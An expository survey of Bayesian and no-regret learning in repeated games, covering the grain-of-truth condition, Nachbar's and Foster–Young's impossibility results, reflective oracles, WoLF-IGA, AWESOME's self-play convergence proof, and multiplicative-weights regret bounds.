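Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave a condition under which such learners succeed together. Their players repeat a stage game for ever and discount later payoffs. Each knows its own payoffs and sees every action, but needn't know the other players' payoffs. Let $\mu$ be the true probability distribution over infinite courses of play, given the strategies the players actually use. Let $\mu_i$ be the distribution that player $i$ expects, given its own strategy and its beliefs about the others. The condition is that for every player $i$ and every set $E$ of infinite courses of play,

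$$\mu(E)>0\;\Rightarrow\;\mu_i(E)>0$$

Under absolute continuity, a player may consider the truth very unlikely but must not give probability zero to anything that has a positive chance of happening. If this condition holds and all players best-respond to their beliefs, their forecasts of future play become accurate, and play then comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

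The simplest way to meet the condition is for each prior to give some weight $w>0$ to the opponent's actual strategy. Kalai and Lehrer call this a grain of truth. The learner then gives every history at least $w$ times its true probability. Bad forecasts tend to lower the ratio of the learner's probability to the true one, and since this ratio cannot fall below $w$, they must become rare. The expected total forecasting error over the whole game, measured by relative entropy, is at most $\ln(1/w)$. If $w$ is one in a thousand, the learner will misjudge the probability of some action by more than 0.1 in at most about 345 rounds on average, although those rounds may come late.

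The theorem does not require the players to use the same algorithm or the same prior. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example in which two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma consider only strategies that cooperate until round $t$ or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect for ever. The family includes the strategy with infinite $t$, which never defects first. A best response to any prior over the family is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon and then defect for ever, which is itself a strategy in the family. Two players with very different priors can therefore both have a grain of truth, provided that each gives every member some weight. They end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever, and both outcomes are equilibria. But if the family also includes tit-for-tat,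 the best response is no longer a member.

### Two copies that misjudge each other

Identical learners can fail to meet the condition. Suppose two copies of a Bayesian learner play Rock-Paper-Scissors. Their prior gives probability 1/2 to an opponent who always chooses each move with equal probability, and probability $2^{-k}$, for $k=2,3,\ldots$, to one who plays Rock $k$ times and then chooses each move with equal probability.

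Each copy assigns probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3 to the other opening with Rock, and 1/6 each to Paper and Scissors. Paper therefore has an expected payoff of 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2, compared with 0 for Rock and −1/2 for Scissors. None of the strategies in the prior reacts to the learner's moves, so the best move for this round is also best in the long run, and both copies open with Paper.

Each copy has now seen the other play Paper. This rules out every strategy that starts with Rock, so each becomes certain that the other plays uniformly. Against uniform play, all three moves have an expected payoff of 0, so any choice is a best response. If the algorithm breaks ties by playing Rock, both copies play Rock forever. After a hundred Rocks in a row, each still assigns a probability of one third to the other playing Rock next. Either copy could have earned 1 per round by switching to Paper.

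The prior gives the opponent's moves "Paper, then Rock $n$ times" a probability of $\frac12(\frac13)^{n+1}$. This is positive for every $n$, so no finite record of play contradicts the learner's beliefs. But the probability approaches zero as $n$ grows, while the true probability is 1. The infinite sequence therefore has probability zero under the prior, which violates absolute continuity.

The same prior works with a different tie-breaking rule. If the copies choose at random when they are indifferent, each plays Paper once and then plays uniformly. Each copy then assigns every event at least 1/6 of its true probability, and its forecasts are exactly right from the second round onwards. The players are copies with the same prior in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from how the algorithm breaks ties, which best response alone doesn't determine.

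Adding the missing strategy to the prior doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the designer gives a small weight to "Paper, then Rock for ever". After the opening Paper, each copy considers Rock slightly more likely than the other moves, so it plays Paper again. This second Paper rules out the added strategy, so each copy becomes certain that the other plays uniformly, and both play Rock for ever. Their actual play is "Paper, Paper, then Rock for ever", which is again missing from the prior.

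The two copies at least draw every round, which gives them the security value of 0. A stranger who always plays Paper would beat the original learner in every round after the first, and the learner would never change its mind.

### Nachbar's theorem

Nachbar (1997) showed in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that this problem is much more general. Each player has a class of "conventional" strategies, such as all those that a certain kind of program can carry out. Their beliefs are broad enough that both players would learn to predict play if both used conventional strategies. Under the conditions below, at least one player then has no conventional best response. If that player best-responds, it must use an unconventional strategy, which the opponent may not learn to predict.

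The main condition is that the classes are neutral. A neutral class doesn't depend on the payoffs or on the names of the players and actions, and it doesn't shrink when a player gains actions. It includes trivial variants of its members, such as a strategy that plays Paper whenever the original would play Rock. For every randomised strategy in the class, it includes a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomised strategy might take. The usual limits on a strategy's complexity produce neutral classes.

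The theorem covers discounted two-player games in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is never worse than the alternatives. In general the players must also be sufficiently impatient, but in some games, including Rock-Paper-Scissors, it holds for any degree of patience. It does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection is dominant. The family of strategies in the earlier example also isn't neutral, since it includes "cooperate, then defect forever" but not "defect, then cooperate forever".

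The proof is easy to follow in Rock-Paper-Scissors. For any deterministic strategy in the class, a trivial variant always plays the move that beats it. Neutrality puts this variant in the opponent's class. A learner able to predict the variant would eventually foresee that it would lose every round, and would abandon its strategy. The strategy is therefore not a best response. Randomised strategies are not best responses either, because a randomised strategy is a best response only if every deterministic strategy in its support is one.

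One natural class is the computable strategies, those that a computer could run. In the working-paper version, Nachbar (1996) shows that if a player's prior gives weight to every deterministic computable strategy, none of those strategies remains even an approximate best response throughout the game. A player with a computable prior can compute an approximate best response, but such a prior must leave out some computable strategies because no program can list them all.

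Nachbar also applies the argument to copies of the same strategy. In a version of chicken, players earn 10 and 9 if they choose different actions, but only 0 or 1 each if they choose the same one. Two copies of a deterministic strategy always choose the same action, and either would gain by switching. So no deterministic strategy is a best response to beliefs that would let the player learn to predict its own copy. Copies that randomise evenly are in equilibrium and average 5 each, but only if each already expects the other to do the same. Nachbar concludes that beliefs must be naive to some degree.

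The theorem implies that cautious beliefs are not enough to make learning succeed, but it does not rule out success. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalised the result. In reply, *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) argues that the learnability requirement is too strong, because convergence to an equilibrium requires only that players can learn optimal play, not every possible combination of conventional strategies. Norman shows that this weaker requirement can be met in many of the games that the theorem covers, including coordination games.

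### Foster and Young's theorem

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) reached a stronger conclusion without restricting the players' beliefs. The paper takes a finite two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, such as Rock-Paper-Scissors, and adds a small random amount to each payoff before play begins. These amounts are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, and each player learns only its own payoffs. The players discount the future, maximise their expected payoffs exactly, and base their forecasts on the actions they observe. If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, even approximately. Play also fails to approach any Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

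The reason is simplest for players who care only about the current round. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both players could predict each other, neither could settle on one side of the coin, because the opponent would exploit it. They would have to randomise. But a player that maximises exactly will randomise only if it is indifferent. Suppose player B expects player A to play heads with probability 0.127. B is then indifferent only if

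$$0.127\,u(H,H)+0.873\,u(T,H)=0.127\,u(H,T)+0.873\,u(T,T)$$

where $u$ is B's payoff and A's action comes first. Payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy this equation with probability zero. There are only countably many possible histories, and so only countably many forecasts, which means that the chance of B ever being indifferent is still zero. Most of the proof extends this argument to players who care about the future.

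The theorem applies to any pair of learning rules, including two copies of the same rule. Two companies that license the same bidding program, for example, may know everything about each other's software but not each other's costs. But the theorem depends on exact maximisation, so it doesn't cover players who randomise between actions that are almost equally good. Players who never learn to predict each other can also produce regular averages. Foster and Young note that under fictitious play, the long-run frequencies of actions approach the equilibrium in games like Matching Pennies.

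### Learners within their own class of hypotheses

The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Leike and colleagues solved it in 2016 using a reflective oracle. This is an idealised device that a program can query to determine whether some program $T$, possibly itself, outputs 1 on input $x$ with a probability greater than $p$.

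Questions of this kind can create paradoxes. A program might query the oracle about which of two actions it is more likely to take, and then take the other. Any definite answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly $p$. In this example it must give each answer half the time, so the program takes each action with probability 1/2 and neither is more likely.

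The class consists of all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including every computable strategy. It also includes a best response to a suitable prior over the class, because a program can use the oracle to compare the values of two actions. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random. Its answers therefore replace the tie-break that caused the problem in Rock-Paper-Scissors, and they must be consistent with the behaviour of every program that uses the oracle. Deterministic best responses also exist, but they are typically outside the class. Excluding them lets the construction avoid Nachbar's theorem, since a neutral class would have to include some of them.

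No computer can run a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable. A program can approximate it by searching through partial oracles that answer more and more questions with increasing precision. The program tests each partial oracle by running the relevant programs for a limited number of steps, and backtracks when it reaches a dead end. The players must also use the same oracle. Since there are many reflective oracles, this requires them to coordinate in advance, although they may use different algorithms and priors.

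Leike and colleagues stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to Bayesian learners of this kind, but didn't give a full proof. Wyeth and colleagues supplied one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They construct a strategy $\zeta$ within the class such that, for every strategy $\pi$ in the class, there is a constant $c>0$ with

$$\zeta(h)\ge c\,\pi(h)\quad\text{for every history }h$$

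Here $\zeta(h)$ and $\pi(h)$ are the probabilities that the two strategies assign to the player's own actions in $h$. A player who models each opponent as $\zeta$ therefore satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's condition against any opponents from the class. If all players do this and best-respond, they approach an approximate equilibrium in any known repeated game with computable payoffs. This does not contradict Foster and Young's theorem, because there are only countably many computable payoffs, so a draw from a continuous distribution almost never produces one.

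Bayesian learners can still fail if they don't know the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players repeatedly play Matching Pennies. The player who wants the coins to match repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The first player wins two thirds of the time. The second wins one third of the time and could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads. But each player's prior leads it to believe that any deviation from its own pattern will probably lead to a payoff of zero for ever, so neither deviates and neither finds out that this belief is false.

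Thompson sampling solves this problem by making the learner explore. The learner draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. The strategies mentioned earlier, which become approximate best responses to each other in any computable game, use Thompson sampling with suitable priors over the class. The theorem about them gives no rate of convergence. It also measures success only from the current position, so a learner that has provoked permanent punishment still counts as successful if it responds well to the punishment.

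Convergence to an equilibrium also does not guarantee a good payoff, since permanent defection is an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans and colleagues, the learner treats itself as part of the environment and predicts its own actions along with everything else. It can then take its own cooperation as evidence that a similar program will cooperate too. This can favour cooperation even in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best response is to defect. The most general version starts from a Solomonoff prior, which covers all programs and favours short ones but cannot be computed exactly.

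## How identical copies make convergence provable

Bayesian learners need beliefs that allow for each other's strategies, and Nachbar's theorem shows how hard such beliefs are to find. A theorist can avoid this problem by assuming self-play. This assumption specifies which algorithm the other players run, so the theorist can work out what they will do without requiring the learner to have the right beliefs about them.

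The best-known results of this kind start from two requirements that first appeared in *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2001). *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2002) then proved convergence in self-play for a restricted class of games.

### Rationality and convergence

Bowling and Veloso called their requirements rationality and convergence. A learner is rational if its strategy approaches a best response whenever the other players' strategies settle into stationary ones. It is convergent if its own strategy settles into a stationary one.

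Either requirement is easy to meet alone. An agent that computes an equilibrium and plays it forever converges against every opponent. But in Rock-Paper-Scissors, it would average 0 against an opponent who always plays Rock, even though Paper would win every round.

No algorithm can meet both requirements against every opponent, as Powers and Shoham (2004) point out in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*. Suppose the opponent in Rock-Paper-Scissors knows the learner's algorithm and can calculate its probabilities. The opponent plays Rock until the learner's probability of Paper exceeds 0.9, then plays Scissors until the learner's probability of Rock exceeds 0.9, and then repeats the cycle. A rational learner must pass 0.9 each time, because otherwise the opponent would play the same move forever and the learner would have failed to learn the best response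 to it. The learner's strategy therefore keeps swinging back and forth and never converges.

The convergence requirement therefore has to apply to a limited class of opponents, and Bowling and Veloso chose identical copies of the learner. One argument for this choice is that a designer who ignores copies assumes nobody else will have an equally good algorithm.

Rationality and convergence together lead to a Nash equilibrium. If all the players are rational in Bowling and Veloso's sense and all their strategies settle down, each player ends up facing stationary opponents, so its strategy approaches a best response to theirs. Since this is true of every player, the strategies they approach form a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, although its payoffs may be low, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This step doesn't require the players to use the same algorithm, but self-play matters for proving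 that their strategies settle down at all.

### WoLF-IGA

The proof for Bowling and Veloso's algorithm, WoLF-IGA, shows how much it helps to know the opponent's algorithm. WoLF-IGA is a form of gradient ascent, in which each player repeatedly shifts its probabilities in the direction that raises its expected payoff against the opponent's current strategy.

In Matching Pennies, let $\alpha$ be the probability of heads for the player who wants the coins to match, and $\beta$ the probability of heads for the other player. With payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plain gradient ascent by both players gives

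$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=4\left(\beta-\tfrac12\right),\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=-4\left(\alpha-\tfrac12\right)$$

These equations describe a circle around the equilibrium, where both probabilities are 1/2. If the players start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, their probabilities keep circling the equilibrium at a distance of 0.4.

WoLF, short for "Win or Learn Fast", is a rule under which a player changes its strategy slowly while it is winning and quickly while it is losing. The player is winning if its current strategy earns more against the opponent's current strategy than its equilibrium strategy would. In Matching Pennies, a player is winning exactly when its probability of playing heads is moving away from 1/2, so the rule slows movement away from the equilibrium and speeds up movement towards it.

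The circle then becomes an inward spiral. Each circuit multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $(\ell_{\min}/\ell_{\max})^2$, where $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the slow and fast learning rates. If the fast rate is twice the slow one, the distance falls from 0.4 to 0.1 after one circuit and to 0.025 after two.

This calculation needs both equations because each player's best strategy changes as the other learns. Together, the equations describe a single system whose path a theorist can calculate, which would be impossible if the second player's rule were unknown. Self-play is a convenient way to supply the second equation, but the rules don't have to be identical here. If one player uses WoLF-IGA with the rates above and the other uses plain gradient ascent, the distance still halves on each circuit.

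The theorem is limited to two players with two actions each and visible probabilities. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that it also requires the players to adjust their probabilities in infinitely small steps. Bowling and Veloso defined a practical version of the algorithm for larger games but supported it only with experiments. In three-player Matching Pennies, three copies of this version settled down when the fast rate was three times the slow rate, but not when it was twice as large.

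In 2004, Bikramjit Banerjee and Jing Peng's algorithm ReDVaLeR removed the limits on players and actions, but it still had to see the other players' probabilities. Conitzer and Sandholm argue that this is a powerful assumption. ReDVaLeR can check whether the opponents' probabilities are changing, and it aims for an equilibrium if they are and a best response if they aren't. A player that sees only moves cannot do this, because even a stationary opponent's observed frequencies vary by chance.

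### How AWESOME works

Conitzer and Sandholm introduced AWESOME ("Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium") in 2003. It works for any finite number of players and actions, and during play it requires observing only the players' moves. Each player must know the whole stage game, including the other players' payoffs, and computes an equilibrium of it before play begins.

The algorithm divides play into epochs and draws conclusions only at the end of each one. It begins by playing its part of the equilibrium, on the hypothesis that everyone else is doing the same. After each epoch, it compares each player's action frequencies with the equilibrium probabilities. If any frequency is off by more than a tolerance $\epsilon_e$, it rejects the hypothesis, picks one of its actions at random and starts playing it in every round.

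AWESOME now relies on the weaker hypothesis that all players are stationary. If another action would have done clearly better against the action frequencies of the latest epoch, it switches to that action. It also compares each player's frequencies with those of the previous epoch. If any frequency has changed by more than a second tolerance $\epsilon_s$, it restarts, discarding everything it has learned and returning to its part of the equilibrium. The 2003 version's pseudocode skips this test for one epoch after the random choice.

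AWESOME also applies these tests to its own moves, so once $\epsilon_s$ is below 1, switching actions makes it restart after the next epoch. It can stay with a best response only if it initially picked that action at random, and each restart gives it another chance to do so.

The epochs must get longer and the tolerances tighter. Suppose instead that every epoch lasted 100 rounds and the tolerance were always 0.1. A player who mixed evenly in Rock-Paper-Scissors would have about a 3 per cent chance per epoch of playing Rock too often or too rarely to pass the test. Such a false alarm would be certain to happen eventually, and to happen again after every restart. AWESOME would also never detect an opponent whose probabilities were always within 0.1 of the equilibrium.

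Conitzer and Sandholm solve both problems with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity $X$ strays far from its mean:

$$P\big(|X-\mathbb{E}X|\ge s\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{s^2}$$

The frequency of an action over $N$ independent rounds has a variance of at most $1/(4N)$, so the chance that it is off by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $1/(4N\epsilon^2)$. If $N$ grows fast enough, this chance shrinks from epoch to epoch even as $\epsilon$ shrinks. If the chances of a false alarm have a finite sum over all epochs, there is a positive probability that no false alarm ever occurs.

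The schedule in the proof gives epoch $t$ a probability of at least $2^{-1/t^2}$ of passing without a false alarm. Multiplying these bounds over all epochs gives $2^{-\pi^2/6}$, or about 0.32. The schedule requires very long epochs. With $\epsilon_s = 1/t$, as in the experiments, epochs 1, 2 and 3 of Rock-Paper-Scissors last 48, 340 and 1,296 rounds, and epoch 10 lasts about 105,000.

### The proof for stationary opponents

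Conitzer and Sandholm prove that if all the other players eventually become stationary, AWESOME converges to a best response with probability 1. AWESOME forgets everything when it restarts, so each restart has at least some fixed positive probability of being the last, and one eventually will be. The probability that it stops restarting without reaching a best response is zero.

For the first part, Chebyshev's inequality gives a positive probability that the opponents' frequencies stay within $\epsilon_s/2$ of their true probabilities in every epoch. Consecutive epochs then never differ by more than $\epsilon_s$, so the opponents always pass the test for being stationary. If AWESOME has rejected the equilibrium hypothesis, it has at least a one-in-$|A|$ chance of picking a best response at random, where $|A|$ is the largest number of actions any player has. It will then keep that action,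 because it switches only if another action seems better by more than

$$n\,|A|\,\epsilon_s\,\mu$$

where $n$ is the number of players and $\mu$ is the gap between its own best and worst payoffs. The margin is wide enough that sampling error alone can't cause a switch.

For the second part, suppose one opponent's true probability of some action differs from the equilibrium by $d$. The tolerance eventually falls below $d/2$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the observed frequency is within $d/2$ of the true one approaches 1 as the epochs lengthen, so AWESOME is certain to detect the difference eventually. The same reasoning applies if AWESOME is playing an inferior action. The switching margin eventually falls below the payoff AWESOME is losing, so AWESOME switches and then restarts.

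### Where the self-play proof uses sameness

Copies of AWESOME are not stationary, so the proof for stationary opponents doesn't cover them. The self-play proof starts by showing that all copies always hold the same hypotheses. They see the same moves, compare them with the same equilibrium, and use the same epochs and tolerances, so when one copy rejects a hypothesis, they all do.

AWESOME tests its own moves so that all copies reject a hypothesis together. Suppose a copy mixes evenly in Rock-Paper-Scissors but by chance plays Rock in 60 per cent of an epoch's rounds. The other copies observe only its moves, not its strategy, so they may reject the equilibrium hypothesis. The first copy must then reject it too, and applying the same test to its own moves ensures that it does. Against opponents that aren't copies, this self-test would only discard a hypothesis that might be true.

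The copies must also use the same epoch schedule. Two copies with different epoch lengths would compare different stretches of play and could reach different conclusions. The same could happen if identical programs started counting epochs at different times.

Once the copies are synchronised, the rest of the proof resembles the earlier one. Chebyshev's inequality shows that, after any restart, there is a positive probability that no copy ever has an unlucky epoch, in which case they all play the precomputed equilibrium forever. If a copy does have one, every copy picks an action at random. If the resulting actions form a pure equilibrium (one in which no copy randomises), no copy gains by switching, so they keep playing it even if it isn't the equilibrium they computed. Otherwise, some copy eventually switches and they all restart.

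Copies can coordinate like this without communicating because they share the same design choices. Conitzer and Sandholm suggest that if every player could observe everyone's payoffs, copies could also explore an unknown game together before computing an equilibrium. But a shared algorithm doesn't reveal the other players' payoffs. Conitzer and Sandholm cite a result by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that, at least in continuous time, players need some knowledge of each other's payoffs to converge to a Nash equilibrium.

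The copies in this proof learn rather little about each other. They agree on an equilibrium before the first round, and the simplest way for them to converge is to keep playing it and never reject the hypothesis that the others are doing the same. The AWESOME players in Conitzer and Sandholm's self-play experiments never rejected it, either in Rock-Paper-Scissors or in Shapley's game, where fictitious play cycles forever. The plots cover 2,500 rounds, enough for only a handful of tests on the schedule above.

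### Copies that compute different equilibria

In a game with several equilibria, copies may not all compute the same one. DiGiovanni and Zell say the assumption that they do is burdensome and may be impossible to guarantee in practice.

Two copies of the same program don't always reach an equilibrium. In Powers and Shoham's version of Chicken, a player who dares while the other yields gets 4, and the one who yields gets 1. Each gets 2 if both yield and nothing if both dare. Suppose the program selects the equilibrium in which player 1 dares and player 2 yields. If each copy treats itself as player 1, both will dare.

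In this game the copies recover. Each soon notices that the other is not yielding, so both reject the equilibrium hypothesis and pick actions at random. Half the time, one dares and the other yields. Both are then playing best responses, so they keep those actions forever. Otherwise, both eventually switch, which makes them restart and try again. They therefore reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1, after two attempts on average.

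But the attempts can be very long. The switching margin in this game is $16\epsilon_s$, and a player facing a darer gains only 1 by yielding. With $\epsilon_s=1/t$, copies that both pick daring must wait until epoch 16 before the margin is small enough for them to switch. They get nothing for about 1.6 million rounds, although either could have got at least 1 per round by yielding. Conitzer and Sandholm leave open which schedules would be fast.

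The argument also doesn't extend automatically to every game with a pure equilibrium. If copies expect different equilibria, one may reject its hypothesis an epoch earlier than another. The proof then no longer applies, because it relies on the copies' hypotheses always matching.

Without a pure equilibrium, disagreement can prevent convergence. Suppose two players each choose one of two rooms and one side of a coin. If they choose different rooms, both get 0. If they choose the same room, they play Matching Pennies, where the winner gets 3 and the loser gets 1. In one equilibrium, both choose room 1 and pick heads or tails with equal probability. In another, they do the same in room 2. The game has no pure equilibrium, because players in different rooms would each rather join the other, and the loser in a shared room would rather have picked the other side.

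Suppose one copy has computed the equilibrium in room 1 and the other the one in room 2. Each goes to the room in its equilibrium, finds the other isn't there, and eventually rejects the equilibrium hypothesis. They then pick fixed actions, but at least one can always do better, so sooner or later one switches and both restart. They go back to separate rooms and repeat the cycle forever.

Copies with different precomputed equilibria fail in the same way in any two-player game whose equilibria all require both players to randomise. AWESOME randomises between its actions only while it is playing its part of the precomputed equilibrium, and at least one of these copies will eventually detect that the other isn't playing as expected.

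Conitzer and Sandholm suggest a remedy for games with finitely many equilibria, which is for each copy to choose one at random after every restart. Sooner or later the choices might coincide. They mention this only in a footnote and don't prove that it works. It would also scale badly, since ten copies choosing independently among three equally likely equilibria would all agree only once in 19,683 attempts. (Some later algorithms have copies identify each other through a prearranged sequence of moves.)

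Banerjee and Peng (2005), in *Unifying Convergence and No-regret in Multiagent Learning*, tried to do without the agreement. Their algorithm changes the probability of an action faster when that probability is below its equilibrium value and more slowly when it is above, and the difference between the two rates shrinks over time. Each player needs to know only its own part of some equilibrium, but it must see the other players' probabilities.

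Identical copies provably converge in every game with two players and two actions each, even if they start from different equilibria. For larger games, the proof covers only those with a single equilibrium in which every player gives every action a positive probability, so the copies cannot choose different equilibria. Even then, the players must know some facts about the whole group, including how many players there are and the highest payoff any of them can get.

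### Are the two requirements minimal?

Conitzer and Sandholm describe rationality and convergence in self-play as minimal requirements. They mean that an algorithm that fails either one is unsatisfactory, not that meeting both is enough.

They defend each requirement with examples. An opponent may be stationary even though a sensible player would stop using a strategy that does badly. A person may have written a fixed strategy by hand, a faulty program may be unable to adapt, or a player may be content with any payoff above a low threshold. The opponent may also be a natural process with no goals.

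Conitzer and Sandholm argue for convergence to an equilibrium of the stage game, rather than of the repeated game, because it is more robust. Whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium of the repeated game depends on how much the players value future payoffs. If they care only about the current round, the only equilibria left are those of the stage game. An algorithm that should work for any degree of patience must therefore be able to reach one of these. Such an equilibrium is sometimes the only sensible outcome, but it doesn't follow that patient players should settle for it. Conitzer and Sandholm accept that other equilibria can be better for everyone.

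A more serious objection, raised by Powers and Shoham (2005) in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, is that neither WoLF-IGA nor AWESOME guarantees any payoff against opponents that keep adapting and are not copies of the learner. They add that such opponents could exploit both algorithms without limit.

Rock-Paper-Scissors shows how bad this can be for AWESOME. Suppose the opponent knows the schedule used in the experiments and plays Rock for the first 50 or so rounds, until AWESOME rejects the equilibrium hypothesis and commits to a random action. The opponent sees that action and plays the move that beats it. Because of the wide switching margin, AWESOME loses for about 28,000 rounds before it changes its action. The opponent adjusts after one round and wins for about another 27,000, until AWESOME restarts. This cycle repeats forever, so AWESOME averages almost −1 per round,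 although it could have secured 0 by never leaving the equilibrium.

Conitzer and Sandholm agree that convergence against a wider class of learners would be desirable. Currently, a single player using a different algorithm can remove the guarantee for a whole group. Nine copies of AWESOME are certain to converge among themselves, but if a tenth player keeps changing its behaviour, all nine restart each time they detect a change.

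## Regret bounds that hold against anyone, and what improves when all players use one algorithm

AWESOME has guarantees against copies of itself and stationary opponents, but an adaptive opponent running a different algorithm can beat it in almost every round. By contrast, several simple algorithms keep their external regret below a constant multiple of $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds against any opponents, including adaptive ones. When all players use suitable algorithms, as they can in self-play, regret grows much more slowly or stops growing.

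### Multiplicative weights

The best-known algorithm of this kind is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. Suppose the learner has $d$ actions and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Let $u_t(a)$ be what action $a$ would have earned against the opponents' moves in round $t$. Every action starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the learner multiplies the weight of each action by $e^{\eta u_t(a)}$, where $\eta$ is a small learning rate, and it chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights:

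$$x_t(a)=\frac{w_t(a)}{W_t},\qquad w_t(a)=\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{s<t}u_s(a)\Big),\qquad W_t=\sum_a w_t(a)$$

With $\eta=0.1$, if one action would have earned 10 more than another so far, the learner is about 2.7 times as likely to play the higher-earning one next.

Arora, Hazan and Kale, in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, observe that the analyses of such methods usually rely on an exponential potential function. Here the potential is just the total weight $W_t$. Let $U_t=\sum_a x_t(a)u_t(a)$ be the learner's expected payoff in round $t$. Since $e^z\le 1+z+z^2$ for $z$ between 0 and 1,

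$$W_{t+1}=W_t\sum_a x_t(a)\,e^{\eta u_t(a)}\le W_t\,(1+\eta U_t+\eta^2)\le W_t\,e^{\eta U_t+\eta^2}$$

The total weight starts at $d$, so after $T$ rounds it is at most $d\exp(\eta\sum_t U_t+\eta^2T)$. It is also at least the weight of any single action $a$, which is $\exp(\eta\sum_t u_t(a))$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T u_t(a)-\sum_{t=1}^T U_t\;\le\;\frac{\ln d}{\eta}+\eta T$$

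Setting $\eta=\sqrt{\ln d/T}$ makes the right-hand side $2\sqrt{T\ln d}$. With three actions, the bound is about 210 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.021 per round. Over a million rounds, it falls to about 0.002 per round. If $T$ is unknown, the learner can start with a guess, then double it and restart each time the game runs longer than the guess. This multiplies the bound by less than 3.5.

The proof makes no assumption about how the opponents choose their moves. They may know the algorithm and the whole history, as long as they can't foresee the learner's next random draw. The bound does require the learner to know what its other actions would have earned. If it sees only the payoff of the action it played, the best general bounds are larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$.

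Low external regret also keeps a player's average payoff from falling far below its security value. The player's safest mixture of actions earns at least the security value in every round, and the best single action in hindsight does at least as well as any mixture. Payoffs in Rock-Paper-Scissors range from −1 to 1, which doubles the bound, so multiplicative weights averages at least about −0.04 over 10,000 rounds in expectation. This holds even against the opponent who beats AWESOME almost every time. But the learner still ends up defecting against tit-for-tat, because external regret doesn't account for how an opponent would have reacted to different actions. An opponent who knows the algorithm may also be able to steer it.

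No algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{T}$ rate against every opponent. Suppose a coin flip decides in each round which of two actions pays 1 and which pays 0. Any learner expects to earn $T/2$, because the flips are random and there is nothing to learn. By chance, one action will have earned about $0.4\sqrt{T}$ more than that, which is a regret of 40 after 10,000 rounds.

### What follows when every player has low regret

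A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution $\sigma$ over the players' joint actions from which no player would gain by committing in advance to a fixed action. For every player $i$ and every action $a'$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\,[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\,[u_i(a',a_{-i})]$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions. In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, whereas here their actions may be correlated.

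If every player has low external regret, average play is close to such an equilibrium. To see why, let $\sigma$ be the distribution of the players' joint action in a round picked at random from the $T$ past rounds. The left-hand side is then player $i$'s average payoff, and the right-hand side is the average payoff $a'$ would have earned against the same opposing moves. The right-hand side exceeds the left by at most the player's regret divided by $T$.

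This argument requires every player to have low regret, but they don't have to use the same algorithm. One shop could use multiplicative weights and its rival regret matching, which chooses each action with probability proportional to how much more it would have earned than the learner's actual play, ignoring actions that would have earned less. Its regret is at most $\sqrt{dT}$, or about 173 for three actions and 10,000 rounds. Neither shop could then have gained more than about 0.021 per round from a fixed action. If one player doesn't have low regret, average play may not approach an equilibrium, but the other players' regret bounds still hold.

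A coarse correlated equilibrium can be better or worse than a Nash equilibrium. In Powers and Shoham's version of Chicken, two players who take turns daring and yielding average 2.5 each. Against the same opposing moves, always daring would have averaged 2 and always yielding 1.5, so alternating is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In the Nash equilibrium where both players randomise independently, each averages only 4/3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, Liu and colleagues note that mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium.

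The condition can also permit play that looks foolish. Suppose two Rock-Paper-Scissors players cycle through the three actions in step, drawing every round. Any fixed action would also have averaged 0, so neither has any regret, although either could have won every round by noticing the pattern.

In two-player zero-sum games, such as Matching Pennies, the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, but if both players use multiplicative weights, their round-by-round strategies can keep cycling around it. In other games, even the average strategies may not approach one. In the Chicken example, each player dares half the time, but if both did so independently, either could gain by switching to always daring.

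### Using the last round as a forecast

The coin-flipping opponent is unpredictable, but other learners usually change their strategies gradually. A learner can exploit this by treating the last round as a forecast of the next. Optimistic Hedge does so by counting the latest payoffs twice:

$$x_{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\eta\Big[\sum_{s\le t}u_s(a)+u_t(a)\Big]\Big)$$

Without such a forecast, having all players use the same algorithm doesn't guarantee lower regret. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, 2021) cites a proof that players who all use ordinary Hedge can still have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, even with two players and two actions each.

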